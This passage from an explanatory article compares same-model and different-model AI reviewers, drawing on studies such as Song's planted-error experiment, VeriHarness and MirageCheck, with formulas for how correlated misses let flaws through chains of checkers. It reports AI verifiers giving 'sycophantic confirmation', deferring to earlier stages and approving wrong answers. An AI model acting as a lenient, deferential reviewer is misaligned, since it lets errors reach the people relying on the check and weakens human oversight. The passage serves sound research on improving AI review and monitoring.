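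The best reviewer also depended on the type of document. On tutorials, all six conditions with an outside reviewer scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude reviewing in a new session scored highest. Song did not test these differences for significance.

The study has serious weaknesses. Song is its only author, and it has not gone through formal peer review. It includes 360 Claude sessions from earlier experiments, which have no raw model output on record. Song excluded one run of these because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run. The matching program relied partly on Korean keywords, although two thirds of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. It could also credit a reviewer for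 pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

Planting errors may also favour Claude as a reviewer of its own work. A model that inserts a false statement on request knows that it is false, whereas its accidental errors come from things it doesn't know or doesn't notice. Song's experiment therefore measures how carefully models look for deliberate defects, and it may understate how much an outside reviewer would help with accidental ones. Jin and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they used errors that the models had made by accident.

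### What the same model can add on a second look

A copy of the model that wrote a report can be a useful reviewer even if it shares the author's blind spots, because many errors are not blind spots. A model writing a long report may skip a file, copy a number from an outdated draft or forget a requirement, and would recognise the mistake if someone pointed it out.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a review system on this idea, using the same model as author and reviewer. The tasks were to produce memos, spreadsheets, code patches and similar documents from folders of source files. The model made ten attempts at each task. One copy then examined the points where the attempts disagreed, and another looked for errors in the points where they all agreed. Both could open the source files, run code and use a library of written advice about common mistakes. Another copy, in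 a fresh context, read their reports, chose the best attempt and corrected it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the example of a report on a company's annual revenue. Two attempts take the figure, 100 million, from a draft, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as dollars. The copy that examines disagreements finds from the version history that the final report replaces the draft. The copy that challenges agreement checks the source and finds that the currency is euros. A majority vote among the three attempts would have chosen the wrong figure and the wrong currency.

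The next table gives average scores over five sets of tasks, with each model reviewing its own work.

| Procedure | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| A reviewer with the files and tools chooses an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| The full system chooses an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| The full system also corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |

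Voting hardly helped, which fits the earlier results on repeated samples. Access to the files helped more, and the full system raised the score by over six points with each model. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the improvement must come from what the reviewer had that the author lacked. Zhang and colleagues name four such advantages: the reviewer can see competing answers, has a narrower task, looks up evidence for one specific claim, and has advice about what usually goes wrong.

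These advantages are not equally important. When Zhang and colleagues removed the library of advice, the score fell by 2.1 points for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude. Having one context do both investigations lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Song likewise found little benefit from a fresh context alone. Song measured reviews by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed in a new session and 27.1% when it reviewed in the conversation that had produced the document. The difference was not significant, and the two conditions differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. However, when Claude reviewed a second time in the same conversation, it scored only 21.7%, significantly less than in a new session.

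A fresh context therefore removes one source of bias, the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it supplies no new information. Jin and colleagues tested which information helps by asking models whether a marked region in a scan lay, for example, to the left or right of the middle. When given the region's horizontal position, the models judged a proposed answer correctly in 57% of attempts. They did so in 44% of attempts with the vertical position, which is equally true but irrelevant, and in 48% with no additional fact. More information helps a reviewer only if it distinguishes the proposed answer from the alternatives.

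Their review procedure, MirageCheck, is meant to make the model produce such information itself. After a model has accepted an answer, it solves the question again without seeing that answer. It then writes a neutral question about the visible feature that would decide between the two answers. A fresh copy examines the image and answers only that question. The model then matches this observation to the two answers without being told which one is under review, and keeps its approval only if the observation supports the original.

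The procedure cut the models' acceptance of wrong answers from about 73% to 40%. The published averages imply that it also cut their acceptance of right answers, from about 84% to 62%. The gap between the two rates grew from 11 points to 22, so the reviewers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they were still poor at it.

### Errors that survive a same-model review

Zhang and colleagues also measured what their system missed. On one set of tasks, all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 917 points, and 34% of these were wrong. On the 775 points where the attempts differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. A reviewer can therefore use disagreements to decide where to look, and will often find the correct answer among the attempts. When all the attempts agree on a wrong answer, comparing them reveals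 neither the error nor the correct answer.

Review also helped more when the attempts disagreed. The system scored 6.1 points above their average in those cases, but gained only 0.6 points when all ten attempts gave the same answer.

The copy assigned to challenge agreement never rejected a point that all ten attempts had right, but it let many shared errors stand. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step. It stopped checking at about the point where the reasoning in the attempts had stopped. A blind spot can thus affect which steps a reviewer checks as well as which errors it can recognize.

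Feedback from outside the model reduced this problem. Zhang and colleagues let Claude rewrite the library of advice after it had seen its failures and the graders' verdicts. When the library started out empty, this raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. In both cases, Claude's new advice included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier attempts. Claude could follow this advice, but it needed the graders' verdicts to discover that the advice was necessary.

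The experiment shows that a well-equipped copy is much better than no reviewer. It doesn't show whether a copy is as good as a different model with the same equipment, because Zhang and colleagues used only one model so that any gain would come from the review procedure.

### A weaker different reviewer or a stronger identical one

A developer with the strongest available model must accept a weaker one to get an outside reviewer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weaker the outside reviewer is and how much its errors overlap with the first reviewer's. The table uses the two-level formula for unequal miss rates and assumes that the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws. The first three values of φ are close to those in Song's counts.

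| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | φ with the first | Flaws that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 20% | 0.5 | 12.0% |
| Different and equally good | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Different and somewhat weaker | 32% | 0.3 | 12.0% |
| Different and much weaker | 56% | 0.1 | 13.2% |
| Different and very weak | 86% | 0 | 17.2% |

On these assumptions, an outside reviewer can miss about 60% more flaws than the copy and still be just as useful. If it misses more than that, the copy is better unless the outsider's errors are almost unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the outsider misses 86% of flaws, even complete independence would not make it as useful as the copy.

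Such weak reviewers are common. Judging by Pandit and colleagues' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 21% of the wrong steps in the proofs, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and GPT-4.1 about 86%. The weaker models marked almost every step as correct, so they would have raised few false alarms but provided little protection. Claude Sonnet 4 struggled to find errors in the proofs of the two stronger models, which is what a weaker outside reviewer would have to do.

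Song found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest outside reviewer, caught 20% of the planted errors in an average session when it saw the original request and 24% when it didn't. A Claude review in a new session caught 27%. Gemini's findings overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, but a reviewer that finds few errors will overlap less with any other reviewer. Song advises against using lightweight outside reviewers.

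The RewardBench judges discussed earlier are a partial exception, since a leading model paired with a small one let slightly fewer mistakes through than two leading models. Choosing the better of two responses may be easy enough that small models often succeed where a leading model fails, but checking an olympiad proof is too hard for that. Neither a reviewer's accuracy nor its origin is enough to decide whether to use it, so a developer has to measure both the different model's miss rate and its φ with the first reviewer on the developer's own task.

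Another option is to have the same model think longer. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, mark the proofs, in which each step builds on the last. With low reasoning effort, majority votes over 4 to 16 of its reviews were hardly better than a single review. One review with high reasoning effort did better than the votes, raising the score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a 100-point scale that measures both catching wrong steps and accepting right ones.

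### Three or more levels

With three levels, it may also matter what each one can see. Song describes a pilot, from an earlier preprint by the same author, in which one model served as a worker that produced a result, a verifier that checked it, and a director that checked the verifier. The later stages could see the conclusions of the earlier ones, and according to Song they produced only "sycophantic confirmation". The preprint attributes the benefit of its main design to withholding information between stages, not to having more stages. Song gives no figures for the pilot and does not rely on the preprint's conclusions, so the pilot is at most a warning.

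The two-level formula shows why such deference would be harmful. Suppose that each level copies the verdict of the level below with probability d, and otherwise makes up its own mind independently, missing a flaw with probability m. If the first level misses a flaw, the second also misses it with probability d + (1 − d)m, so

**P(both miss) = m × (d + (1 − d)m) = m² + dm(1 − m).**

This is the earlier formula with d in place of φ. Two evaluators that share nothing except deferring 80% of the time are therefore as correlated as two evaluators with φ = 0.8. If m is 20%, three such levels let through 0.2 × 0.84², or 14.1%, of flaws, compared with 0.8% for three independent levels. Replacing one of the models with a competitor's would not help if the new model deferred just as often.

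Jin and colleagues ran a longer chain, in which a model answered a question, a copy judged the answer, and the first model used the judgment to try again, for five rounds. Depending on the question set, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the judge's approval. Only 1.5–5.9% became correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. When MirageCheck replaced the ordinary judge, accuracy stayed at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but didn't improve the answers. The share of initially wrong answers that the judge approved at some point fell from 88% to 43%.

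VeriHarness can also be read as a chain of three levels: an author, two checkers and a copy that rules on their reports. The two checkers worked separately, whereas each stage below the director in Song's pilot had already seen the previous stage's conclusion. The checkers also passed on evidence, such as the file that a figure came from, so the copy at the top could overturn their findings. With Claude Opus 4.8, the checker for disagreements alone raised the average score by 4.7 points, the checker for agreement alone raised it by 3.0, and both together raised it by 6.4. The two gains would add up to 7.7 if they were entirely separate, so the checkers overlapped only a little. This is a good result for copies of one model, probably largely because they were given different things to look for.

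Zhang and colleagues did not test the system without its top level, so they do not show how much that level adds. To find out, a developer could plant known flaws and count how many each level catches after the level below has missed them, once with the lower level's verdict visible and once with it hidden. The same test would suit chains such as Anthropic's audits, where Claude models investigate, judge and summarise the behaviour of another Claude model. Hiding the lower verdict can remove deference to it, but the system would still miss any flaw that every level would miss on its own.
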